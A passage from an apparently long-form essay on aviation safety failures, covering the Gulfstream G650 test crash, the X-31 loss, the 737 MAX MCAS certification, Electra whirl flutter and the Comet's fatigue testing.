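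The G650 slid off the runway, struck a concrete structure that ruptured a fuel tank, and burned. All four people aboard survived the impact but died from smoke and burns. The airport's fire crew had offered to stand by during tests, but Gulfstream never asked it to and had not told the airport which flights were high-risk. The first fire engine took about four minutes to arrive. The NTSB thought a faster response might not have saved anyone.

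### Two earlier stalls

On 16 November 2010, during flight 88, the pilot who later flew the accident take-off was testing the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground. He raised the nose 3 degrees too far, and just after lift-off the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down, and they landed normally. The team blamed the excessive pitch but did not explain why the aircraft had rolled. They repeated the test immediately and decided that pilots should in future have recent practice in the manoeuvre or work up to it.

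On 14 March 2011, during flight 132, the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right, this time in a simulated engine failure with the accident flight's copilot at the controls. While still in the cockpit, the two pilots attributed the roll to a stall. The engineer who led the take-off tests was also worried that the aircraft had stalled, but it had reached an angle of attack of only 11.5 degrees, and he believed that it could not stall below 13. He and one of the pilots decided that sideslip had caused the roll, and that the roll had been worse because the yaw damper, which automatically steadies the nose, was off. They postponed further engine-failure take-offs until the damper was working.

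They had used the 13-degree prediction to reject the evidence against it. A sudden roll at 11.5 degrees was a good reason to doubt that prediction. The prediction was also higher than the result of Gulfstream's own method, which was 12.2 degrees for that flight, according to the NTSB.

| Angle of attack (degrees) | Flight 88 | Flight 132 | Accident flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall in free air | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
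| Predicted stall near the ground | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Actual stall near the ground | 11.6 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

Gulfstream and the NTSB calculated the actual stall angles for the first two flights only after the accident, using data Gulfstream already had. On flight 132, the airplane stalled 3.2 degrees below its free-air stall angle. Applying the same reduction to the accident flight gives a stall angle of 11.5 degrees, which is close to the actual one and well below the stick shaker's setting.

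The company had assumed a reduction of 2 degrees, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011 the lead engineer instead cut this to 1.6 degrees, apparently because he assumed that a wing can produce as much lift near the ground as in free air. The mistake was understandable, since published sources disagreed on the point.

That month Gulfstream also raised the stick shaker's threshold, because the shaker kept going off and spoiling tests. This cut the margin before the predicted stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The old setting would not have prevented the accident, because it corresponded to 11.6 degrees, still above the angle at which the aircraft actually stalled. But the repeated warnings were a sign that the aircraft was flying too slowly for its weight.

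Gulfstream had investigated similar events properly before. When an earlier jet, the GIV, rolled and scraped a wingtip on take-off, the company found that the jet had stalled 2 degrees early. Gulfstream also wrote two reports on a roll in the next model, the GV. Those events happened on certification flights, and Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's involvement might explain the extra attention. They also ended in a scraped wing and a hard landing, whereas the G650 had landed normally both times.

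### A target speed the aircraft could not reach

The NTSB points out that the crew did not need to know the exact stall angle as long as the take-off speeds were right. At a higher speed, the wing would have stayed well below that angle.

US rules require V2 to be at least 1.13 times the stalling speed. Gulfstream chose that minimum for the G650, then worked backwards to the speeds for lift-off and for raising the nose, using the differences between these speeds on the older G550. This method had suited the GIV, whose tests produced speeds slightly below the legal minimum, so its V2 had to be set at that minimum. The FAA had since changed the formula for the minimum, and the G650 gained more speed between lift-off and 35 feet than the G550 figures allowed for. Even with an aggressive pull on the controls, it was flying faster than V2 when it reached 35 feet.

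Data from the November 2010 tests could have revealed the mistake. But the lead engineer planned the tests, helped run them, analysed the data and wrote the reports, and he finished his draft report on the November tests only about a week before the accident. Gulfstream's manual assigned the analysis to someone else, but the company had not updated the manual since 1998 and no longer followed it. The group that calculated the speeds had not checked them in a simulation, and it did not review the draft until a month after the accident.

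The team tried to solve the problem by changing how pilots flew. In February 2011 a crew experimented with sharper pulls on the control column. The best results took 70 to 75 pounds of force, where the FAA's limit was 75, and the aircraft was still 3 knots too fast. During that flight, the lead engineer said that pulling harder would make things worse. The pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". Gulfstream never formally considered a faster V2.

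Six days before the accident, the lead engineer had the target pitch reduced from 10 degrees to 9 for the flap setting later used in the accident, partly as a precaution. The aircraft needed about 4 more knots to lift off at the lower angle, but nobody raised the target speeds to match. On the eleventh take-off, it left the ground at 135 knots, only 1 knot below its target speed for 35 feet.

By then the pilot had given up the sharp pull, which he disliked and thought the FAA would dislike too. He could now keep the speed down only by raising the nose further as soon as possible, so that the aircraft climbed through 35 feet before it had accelerated much. Over the morning, he paused for less and less time at 9 degrees. The 6,000-foot guarantee did not cover the flap setting used on the last run.

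### A pitch limit with nobody watching it

The day before the accident, the lead engineer told the crew to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees early on. Pitch and angle of attack are the same while the aircraft is on a level runway, so this was a sensible guard against a stall. But a pilot has to exceed 11 degrees later to hold V2 in the climb, and the briefing did not specify when the limit stopped applying. The limit was not on the test cards. Gulfstream's pilots and engineers later disagreed about whether a pilot could exceed even the 9-degree target before lift-off. Those on board mentioned the 11-degree limit only once, before the first take-off.

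The tenth take-off reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off. An engineer in the telemetry trailer beside the runway radioed that the pitch was a little high. The pilot replied that he was trying to capture the target speed, and the tests continued. The NTSB believes a brief pause in pitch at that point probably prevented a stall.

Nobody in the trailer had the job of watching the pitch or stopping the test. The head of the performance group, who was in the trailer, assumed that the lead engineer was watching the pitch. The lead engineer was on the aircraft, running the test and monitoring the flight-control system, with an assistant who had never taken part in these tests.

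A dedicated observer could hardly have saved the last take-off, because the pitch passed 11 degrees only about a tenth of a second before the wing stalled. That left no time for anyone to speak or for the pilot to react. The better opportunity to stop was between runs, such as after the tenth take-off, when quick reactions weren't needed. But the observer would have had to persuade a team focused on technique that the target itself might be wrong.

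Gulfstream's safety review board could have considered that possibility. About 30 people had attended its October 2010 meeting on the take-off tests. But nobody reconvened the board after either roll, or when engineers changed the stall estimate and the stick shaker. The vice president who co-chaired the board learned of those changes only after the accident.

The hazard sheet had not prompted anyone to look for a stall either. It correctly rated engine-failure take-offs as high-risk and listed leaving the runway and hitting the ground as hazards. It did not list a low-altitude stall or an uncommanded roll, although Gulfstream had seen such rolls on two previous aircraft. The crew could therefore see from the sheet that the test was risky, but not that they should guard against a stall or roll.

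### How much the schedule mattered

Gulfstream had promised to certify the G650 by the third quarter of 2011. The certification application expired on 28 September, after which the aircraft would have to meet any newer safety rules. Problems with the aircraft's systems had already caused delays. The FAA asked Gulfstream in July 2010 to adjust its timetable, and two days before the accident the agency complained in writing about the "overly aggressive schedule".

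Some Gulfstream managers considered the dates achievable. The director of flight sciences expected the dates to slip, but said managers avoided extending them because people would then relax. The head of the performance group felt pressure to keep flying.

The NTSB concluded that the schedule had probably contributed to several errors, including continuing before anyone had finished analysing the earlier tests and readily accepting simple explanations for the rolls. Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure was a factor but conceded that its ambitious timetable might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions, which is close to the NTSB's argument. However, the evidence that the schedule contributed is circumstantial. The lead engineer believed that the aircraft had not stalled on flight 132, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the 13-degree figure.

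### Gulfstream's changes and the NTSB's recommendations

Gulfstream accepted full responsibility and stopped this type of testing until December 2011. It recalculated the take-off speeds with a simulation, which raised V2 for the accident conditions from 135 knots to 150, or from 1.13 times the stalling speed to about 1.26. It still met the 6,000-foot guarantee with the higher V2 by increasing maximum take-off thrust by 5 per cent and adopting a gentler technique that pilots could repeat reliably.

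The company also changed the stall warning to allow for height above the ground and added low-altitude stall to the hazard sheet. Fire crews now had to be in position for high-risk tests. During take-off tests, engineers compared results with a simulation on site and stopped testing if they could not explain a difference. A new aviation safety officer reported directly to the company's president. The G650 received its certificate on 7 September 2012.

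The NTSB made ten recommendations. It asked the FAA to warn manufacturers that a wing's maximum lift may be lower near the ground. It asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee, an industry body, to write guidance on running flight tests and managing their risks. They were also to encourage companies to arrange fire cover with airports. The NTSB asked Gulfstream to commission an independent audit before its next major programme and share what it had learned. None of the recommendations gave the FAA authority over development flights, so manufacturers would still decide when a strange result should stop a test.

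### The X-31's unheated probe

When an X-31 research jet was lost on 19 January 1995, people each had some of the necessary information but did not put it together in time. The jet's new airspeed probe worked better at high angles of attack but had no heater, because researchers flying in the desert had thought one unnecessary (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Simulations had shown that ice in the airspeed system could cause a loss of control. Levine writes in *X-31's loss* that the team had circulated a notice about the new probe but had not checked that everyone read and understood it. By then the probe had flown more than 300 times, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact*. Near the end of the flight, the pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, noticed odd readings and told the control room that he was switching on the probe's heat. A controller told him only later that the switch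 did nothing. Engineers had also seen the wrong airspeed but had not told the whole room. Because the probe had iced up, the flight computer adjusted the controls for the wrong speed, and the aircraft pitched up out of control. Lang ejected with serious injuries. A backup control mode could have saved the aircraft if anyone had thought to suggest it. John Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, had heard Lang's message through static and could not make it out. He later said that he should have called a pause so that everyone could say clearly what was going on.

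## The change to MCAS during Boeing 737 MAX flight testing

Boeing and the FAA had almost a year to put together what their people knew about a change to the 737 MAX airliner, while the X-31's team had only minutes to do the same for the iced-up probe. In March 2016, two months after the first flight, Boeing extended flight-control software called MCAS because test pilots had found poor handling near the stall. The FAA's test pilots learned of the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not. The FAA found that the design met its safety rules and certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. MCAS later pushed two airliners into dives that killed all 346 people on board.

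### A handling fault and a software cure

The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. The MAX's engines were too big to mount where the earlier ones had been, so Boeing placed them further forward and higher on the wings. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

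The problem appeared in a wind-up turn, a high-speed turn that the pilot steadily tightens by pulling back on the control column. Pilots could feel the column's resistance decrease as the angle of attack rose, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. When the column becomes lighter, a pilot may accidentally pull too far, and the rules require a smooth response. Small vanes on the wings did not fix the problem, so Boeing turned to software.

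MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the elevator on the stabiliser's trailing edge. They trim the aircraft by adjusting the angle of the whole stabiliser, so that they don't have to hold a constant force on the column. When the angle of attack passed a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold the turn.

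The MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, changing sides from flight to flight. A vane that wrongly showed a high angle could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in level flight. The pilot could counter this with the trim switches on the control wheel, but about five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high. The crew had to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor to stop MCAS from moving it again.

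Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker. That version used data from at least two vanes and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the column.

The FAA also asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), attributes the first version of MCAS mainly to the rules on high-speed handling. Panel members flew wind-up turns in Boeing's simulator with MCAS off and noted nothing unsafe. Losing MCAS in this manoeuvre therefore seems to have been a fairly mild failure, whereas false activation was much more dangerous.

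### How rare a failure has to be

Test pilots can measure how a system behaves when it works, but they can't wait for each possible fault to occur in flight. Engineers therefore carry out a system safety assessment, in which they list the ways a system could fail, classify each failure by severity, and show that it is rare enough for that severity. The table below gives the customary limits for airliners, and its last column applies them to an imaginary fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

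| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Expected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew that may not cope, or death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | One in about 8 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | One in about 800 years |

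A single fault, however unlikely, must also not cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had classified false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have let the system rely on one angle-of-attack vane.

Boeing rated false activation of MCAS as hazardous, which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met this limit partly by counting a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular outer region of its envelope. Multiplying by that chance meant MCAS itself could fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing which handling tests to fly. It's also unclear why the figure should apply to a bad vane, which can give a false reading anywhere in the envelope. The multiplication makes sense only if false activation is much less serious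 in ordinary flight than in the outer region.

### Four seconds or more than ten

The hazardous rating also depended on how quickly a pilot would respond. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used this four-second total as a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

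The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second allowance dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The guidance also describes test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected.

In late 2012, two Boeing pilots flew a simulator in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn and kept moving until they stopped it. One crew worked well together and responded in about four seconds. The other pilot took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The engineer who reported the trial asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would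 not recognise the problem quickly enough.

Boeing kept the hazardous rating, which, according to its records, depended on teamwork and "pilot training to recognize the runaway". It repeated the ten-second result in six revisions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the result, and noted that no specific rule required Boeing to do so. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they had not known about the result.

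One slow response in two trials is little evidence of how often airline pilots would be that slow, but it was enough to show that four seconds was not a safe upper limit.

### The redesign of 30 March 2016

The original MCAS acted only at high speed, and only when the angle of attack and the load factor both exceeded set values. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The load-factor condition gave some protection against a faulty angle-of-attack vane, because an airliner in normal service rarely reaches the required load factor.

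Early in 2016, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near the stall at lower speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes the aircraft's stall behaviour as unacceptable with only the speed trim system, an older function that also adjusts the stabiliser. On 30 March, the programme's leaders approved extending MCAS to cover these conditions.

This required two changes. A pilot can stall an aircraft in straight flight at about 1 g, so MCAS had to activate without a high load factor. It also had to move the stabiliser further, because the force on the tail falls with the square of speed. Boeing's requirements document of July 2015 set the maximum movement at 0.6 degrees, and the revision dated 30 March 2016 set it at 2.5 degrees. This is about a fourfold increase, roughly what the stabiliser would need to produce the same force at half the speed.

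The larger limit made the pilot's response time much more important. The table shows how far one false activation could move the stabiliser before the pilot responded, using the certified rate of 0.27 degrees per second for both versions.

| Pilot's response time | First version | Version approved in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
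| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The first version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who was slow to respond faced the same single stabiliser movement as one who responded in four seconds. The new version took more than nine seconds, which made the ten-second result from 2012 more relevant. At this rate, a stabiliser running for ten seconds would move 2.7 degrees.

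Testing had found a defect, but the fix created a hazard that the earlier safety analysis did not cover. A single faulty angle-of-attack vane could now cause a large nose-down movement in ordinary flight, and MCAS could repeat it.

### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

Some Boeing engineers came close to identifying this hazard. In December 2015, before the redesign, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept opposing his attempts to trim the aircraft in a slow manoeuvre. The engineer who had asked about the vane looked at the data and recommended a formal problem report.

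Two days later, someone asked by email what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but the system Boeing certified did not do that. Another engineer thought the trim problem was not a safety issue, except that a pilot countering MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

At a meeting on 22 June, participants decided that Boeing would raise the angle at which MCAS started, so that it no longer interfered with that test manoeuvre. They also concluded that other systems would react to a failed vane and that the effect of MCAS was small by comparison. They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests.

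The flight test showed a pilot and MCAS working against each other, but the team treated this mainly as a nuisance in a certification manoeuvre. They relied on judgement to settle the more serious question of whether repeated false activation was worse than a single one. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and pilots had considered it no worse. Their reasoning was in an email about the June meeting, but not in the formal certification records.

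### What Boeing updated and who knew

The redesign should have led Boeing to revise the whole chain of safety documents, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did so only in part. The review also found that nobody had designed tests to examine how MCAS would affect a crew.

| Document | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing's internal MCAS requirements | Boeing added the 2.5-degree limit and repeated the 2012 simulator results |
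| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Stabiliser safety assessment | Boeing submitted a revision in November 2016, and the FAA accepted it in December and delegated approval to Boeing |
| Flight-computer safety analysis | The FAA rejected a revision in January 2017, asked for corrections and left final approval to Boeing |
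| Flight crew operations manual | Boeing removed its references to MCAS with the FAA's agreement |

The FAA routinely lets selected Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to them. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people.

The FAA's test pilots knew of the change by the summer of 2016, but The Columbian reported that the engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not know of the increase in power when he recommended delegating its approval. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) that Boeing had sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase. A separate Boeing analysis, which never reached the FAA, had rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as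 potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely.

A few hours after the redesign meeting, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This had been a fair description of the first version of MCAS. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The official who approved the request did not know about it, as the Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) also notes. Boeing's hazardous rating relied partly on trained pilots, but Boeing left MCAS out of their manual. Pilots still trained for a runaway stabiliser in general, and Boeing expected them to treat a false MCAS activation as one.

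### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a badly calibrated vane. The false reading set off the stall warning and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and did so more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

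On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. MCAS had again responded to a false angle of attack reading, this time with four activations. After the first crash, the FAA had told crews to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. Insurance Journal reports that Boeing was working towards a redesign by 12 April. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

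In an ordinary stabiliser runaway, the trim wheel keeps turning and the pilots have few other alarms to distract them. The crews instead faced a stabiliser that MCAS moved in bursts, while the faulty vane set off several warnings that seemed unrelated. The NTSB found that Boeing had not assessed how pilots would respond to this combination, either in its safety assessment or in its simulator tests, which had reproduced the stabiliser movement without the vane failure that would cause it.

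When MCAS activated repeatedly, each stabilizer movement added to the last unless the pilot had fully reversed it. In a simulator, the Lion Air investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without correction.

### Where the investigations and Boeing differ

The final report by Indonesia's investigators, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), spreads the blame most widely. It cites faults in design and certification, maintenance problems at Lion Air and errors by the pilots, as Creedy (2019) summarises in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The House committee puts more blame on Boeing's management and on the FAA, which it considered too close to the company. Its best evidence is the record of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean "greater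 certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim.

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. It also pointed out that it had told regulators about the low-speed extension and that FAA staff had seen the extended system in flight. Boeing said its experts had considered the risk of a faulty vane and expected crews to manage it with familiar techniques. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, defended the MAX as safe because Boeing had followed the certification process. He also admitted that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one vane or could activate repeatedly.

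In a timeline of events, DOT OIG (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS early on as a modification that would rarely activate, so the FAA gave it little attention. In a later audit, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had serious gaps. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also criticised the process, and its members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

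Boeing's account and the investigators' findings are largely compatible. Boeing told some people at the FAA about the change, but a briefing for test pilots could not replace an updated safety assessment. The evidence of intent is less clear. The House staff already knew the outcome when they selected emails from about 600,000 pages of records, and they concluded that they could not easily tell deception from poor judgement.

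### The redesign and the rules in 2026

Boeing's new version of MCAS compares the readings from both vanes and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. These changes make the system less dependent on a quick response from the pilots. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

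Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. This is troubling because one of the assumptions that had failed was about response time, although the new design makes a false activation much less likely.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess each significant change to an existing airliner using realistic pilot response times, update the assessment after later significant changes, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. These requirements directly address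 what went wrong with MCAS, but they still leave the FAA to decide which changes are significant, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor one.

The FAA issued a broader revision of its system-safety rules for airliners in August 2024, more than 20 years after an advisory group had recommended one. Progress has been slower on the Changed Product Rule, which determines how much of an old design a manufacturer must re-examine after changing part of it. The rule covers the changed part and anything the change affects. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack vanes, which were the same as on the previous 737, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover parts that affect the change.

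In June 2026, DOT OIG still listed two recommendations from its 2021 audit as open. One was to update the Changed Product Rule. The other was for the FAA to require formal documentation of approvals by the FAA group that had agreed to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

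## Hazards found in airline service: the Electra, the Comet and the 787 battery

The 737 MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before MCAS caused its first crash. Three older designs, the Lockheed Electra, the de Havilland Comet and the Boeing 787, also passed their flight tests and then failed in service. All three failed well inside the flight envelope, in conditions that test crews had flown many times. Unlike the test aircraft, the Electras that failed had a weakened engine mount, the Comets a fatigued fuselage and the 787s a short-circuited battery cell.

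### Two Electras break up in cruise

The Electra was a four-engined turboprop airliner that US authorities certified in August 1958. On 29 September 1959, a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing at about 15,000 feet over Texas, killing all 34 people on board. The aircraft had flown for only 132 hours. The air was smooth, and the crew's last message, less than two minutes earlier, had been about minor maintenance. On 17 March 1960, a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing in severe turbulence at 18,000 feet over Indiana, and 63 people died.

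The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated US air accidents, had not found the cause of the first crash when the second happened. In both wrecks, marks on the outboard engines and their supports showed that the engines had shaken repeatedly before they tore away.

The explanation was a motion called whirl mode. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so a push on it produces a movement at right angles to the push. If a gust tilts the propeller upwards, the engine mounts push it back down, but it swings left instead. The mounts resist that movement too, and the propeller swings down, then right, then up again, wobbling in the opposite direction to its rotation. If the mounts are sound, the wobble soon dies away.

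If the mounts are weak, the wobble grows larger, damages them further and slows down. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, Near Cannelton, Indiana, March 17, 1960* (1961) gives the wobble's natural frequency on an undamaged Electra as about five cycles a second. The wing twisted at about 3.5 cycles a second and bent at about two. As the mounts weakened, the wobble could slow to three cycles a second and make the wing both bend and twist, which in turn increased the wobble. This process, called whirl flutter, can destroy a wing that resists ordinary flutter very well.

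With the mounts at their full stiffness of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian, whirl mode could not drive the wing at speeds below about 486 knots, which is 120 per cent of the design dive speed. With roughly half that stiffness, it could do so at cruising speed. The Northwest aircraft was flying at about 260 knots.

Tests showed that the whole sequence could take 20 to 40 seconds, which is too short to escape flutter in the usual way, by slowing down. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C, Buffalo, Texas, September 29, 1959* (1961) notes that an Electra took several minutes to slow from 275 knots to 200 after the pilot reduced power. Pulling up into a climb slows an aircraft sooner, but it also loads the wing. The Board suggested that the Braniff pilot had pulled up, which would explain why the left wing seemed to have failed under a strong upward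 load.

### Flight tests on sound engine mounts

Lockheed's original flutter tests had shown that the Electra was free of flutter at and above its normal speeds, and tests after the accidents confirmed this for an undamaged aircraft. The crews had increased the speed without changing the stiffness of the engine mounts. Smaller steps in speed would not have revealed the danger, because an undamaged aircraft had no instability in that range. Engineers had to reduce the stiffness in steps to find it, but the rules did not yet require them to study flutter with a broken mount.

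Engineers could have known about the danger. *Aeroelasticity Matters* (Reed, 1981) reports that two researchers had discovered whirl flutter by calculation in the late 1930s, when it did not matter for existing aircraft. The published theory became relevant when turboprops brought more power and softer mounts, but, as with inertia roll coupling, the designers of the new generation of aircraft did not act on it.

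Two other problems suggested that engineers did not fully understand the outer wing. Soon after the first deliveries, Lockheed dived an Electra to about 405 knots, met turbulence, and afterwards found a fuel leak, broken rivets and a shallow buckle in the wing. Excessive twisting had caused the damage, so Lockheed strengthened the wing. Engineers had also measured stresses only in the inboard propellers, which experience suggested were the critical ones. When they later tested a different make of propeller, they found that stresses in the outboard ones were higher and exceeded acceptable limits. Lockheed fixed this by tilting the engine housings upwards. Both problems involved the wing twisting more than its designers had expected, though neither was whirl flutter.

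### Finding and repairing the weakness

On 20 March 1960 the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, cut the Electra's maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. Five days later it reduced the limit to 225, because both accidents seemed to have happened at about 275 knots. It also ordered an inspection of every Electra within 30 days. On 12 April the Civil Aeronautics Board recommended that the FAA ground them all. *Electras in America*, a newspaper report from that month, records that the FAA's head, Elwood Quesada, kept the speed limits instead.

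Quesada was taking a considerable risk with passengers' lives, since nobody yet knew the cause. Slowing from 275 knots to 225 cuts dynamic pressure by a third, which later tests showed would help against whirl flutter. But they also showed that the speed at which the flutter began depended on how weak the mounts were, so no single speed limit could protect every damaged aircraft.

Lockheed measured wing and engine loads in flight, simulated failures in an engine mount on the ground, and tested three wind-tunnel models. Boeing, Douglas and NASA helped. Reed (2014), in *Edited Oral History Transcript*, remembers engineers working around the clock at NASA's Langley centre, with cots to rest on between shifts.

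*Investigation of Propeller-Power-Plant Autoprecession Boundaries for a Dynamic-Aeroelastic Model* (Abbott, Kelly and Hampton, 1963) describes the tests on the complete model. The model flew in the tunnel on a vertical rod, supporting its own weight, while the team increased the wind speed until an engine began to wobble by itself. Adjustable springs set the stiffness of each engine's mount, strips of foam rubber added damping, and lead weights represented fuel. The team could use a cable to stop the engine's wobble before it caused damage.

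The wobble began at a much lower speed when the team reduced the stiffness or the damping. Weakening two or more engine mounts lowered that speed considerably further. An inboard engine started to wobble more easily than an outboard one, although the outboard engines were involved in both accidents. The results may still be consistent with the accidents, because the team measured when the wobble became self-sustaining, not when it would break the wing.

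Lockheed redesigned the mounts and engine housings and strengthened the wing. According to Reed's 1981 account, the new mounts had enough redundancy that the failure of any one part would not cause flutter. Time reported that test pilots then flew modified Electras for 100 hours. For the most severe test, engineers weakened an engine mount, and the pilots wore parachutes. The FAA lifted the speed limit for modified aircraft in January 1961.

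### What had weakened the mounts?

The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* attributes the engine-mount damage to hard landings. Pilots who were used to older airliners cut the power well above the runway and glided down. On an Electra, cutting the power made the large propellers act as brakes and stopped them from blowing fast air over the wing, so the aircraft dropped. A heavy landing could break the upper engine mount, and because the engine did not droop, nobody would notice the break during a normal walk-round inspection.

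This is plausible, but the FAA presents it more firmly than the accident reports do. Some passengers described the Northwest aircraft's previous landing as very hard, while others thought it normal. The Braniff aircraft had no recorded hard landing, and investigators could not show that any damage in either wreck predated the last flight. The Board thought the most probable explanation for the Northwest crash was earlier damage to the wing, or to the wing and engine housings, that investigators could no longer recognise. It assumed that the Braniff crash had destroyed the evidence of earlier damage or that the damage had never been visible.

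The Board reached its conclusion about the Braniff crash largely by elimination, with some support from witnesses. After investigators played them recordings of twelve noises, the witnesses compared what they had heard to supersonic propellers or jets. The wobble of whirl flutter would have brought the propeller tips close to the speed of sound. The noise also began about 33 seconds before the fuel caught fire, which fits the 20 to 40 seconds that whirl flutter takes. There is therefore reasonably strong evidence that whirl flutter broke the wings, but much weaker evidence about what started it.

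In October 1964, US rules began requiring manufacturers to consider propeller motion and broken engine mounts in their flutter analysis. That is one reason so much of the Cessna SkyCourier's flutter report dealt with failures. The FAA knows of no Electra accident from whirl flutter since the repair.

### The Comet's misleading fatigue test

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline stopped flying its Comets and made changes aimed mainly at possible causes such as fire. It resumed service in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 flights. The two accidents killed 56 people.

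Each flight had stretched the fuselage as the cabin was pressurized, and the repeated stretching had started cracks at the corners of openings. Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment demonstrated this by putting a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumping water into the cabin. Water compresses very little, so the fuselage could split without exploding. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including its flights in service.

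De Havilland had run its own fatigue test, in which a section of fuselage lasted about 18,000 pressurisations. But engineers had earlier used the same section for strength tests at up to twice the normal cabin pressure, and those overloads had made it last longer.

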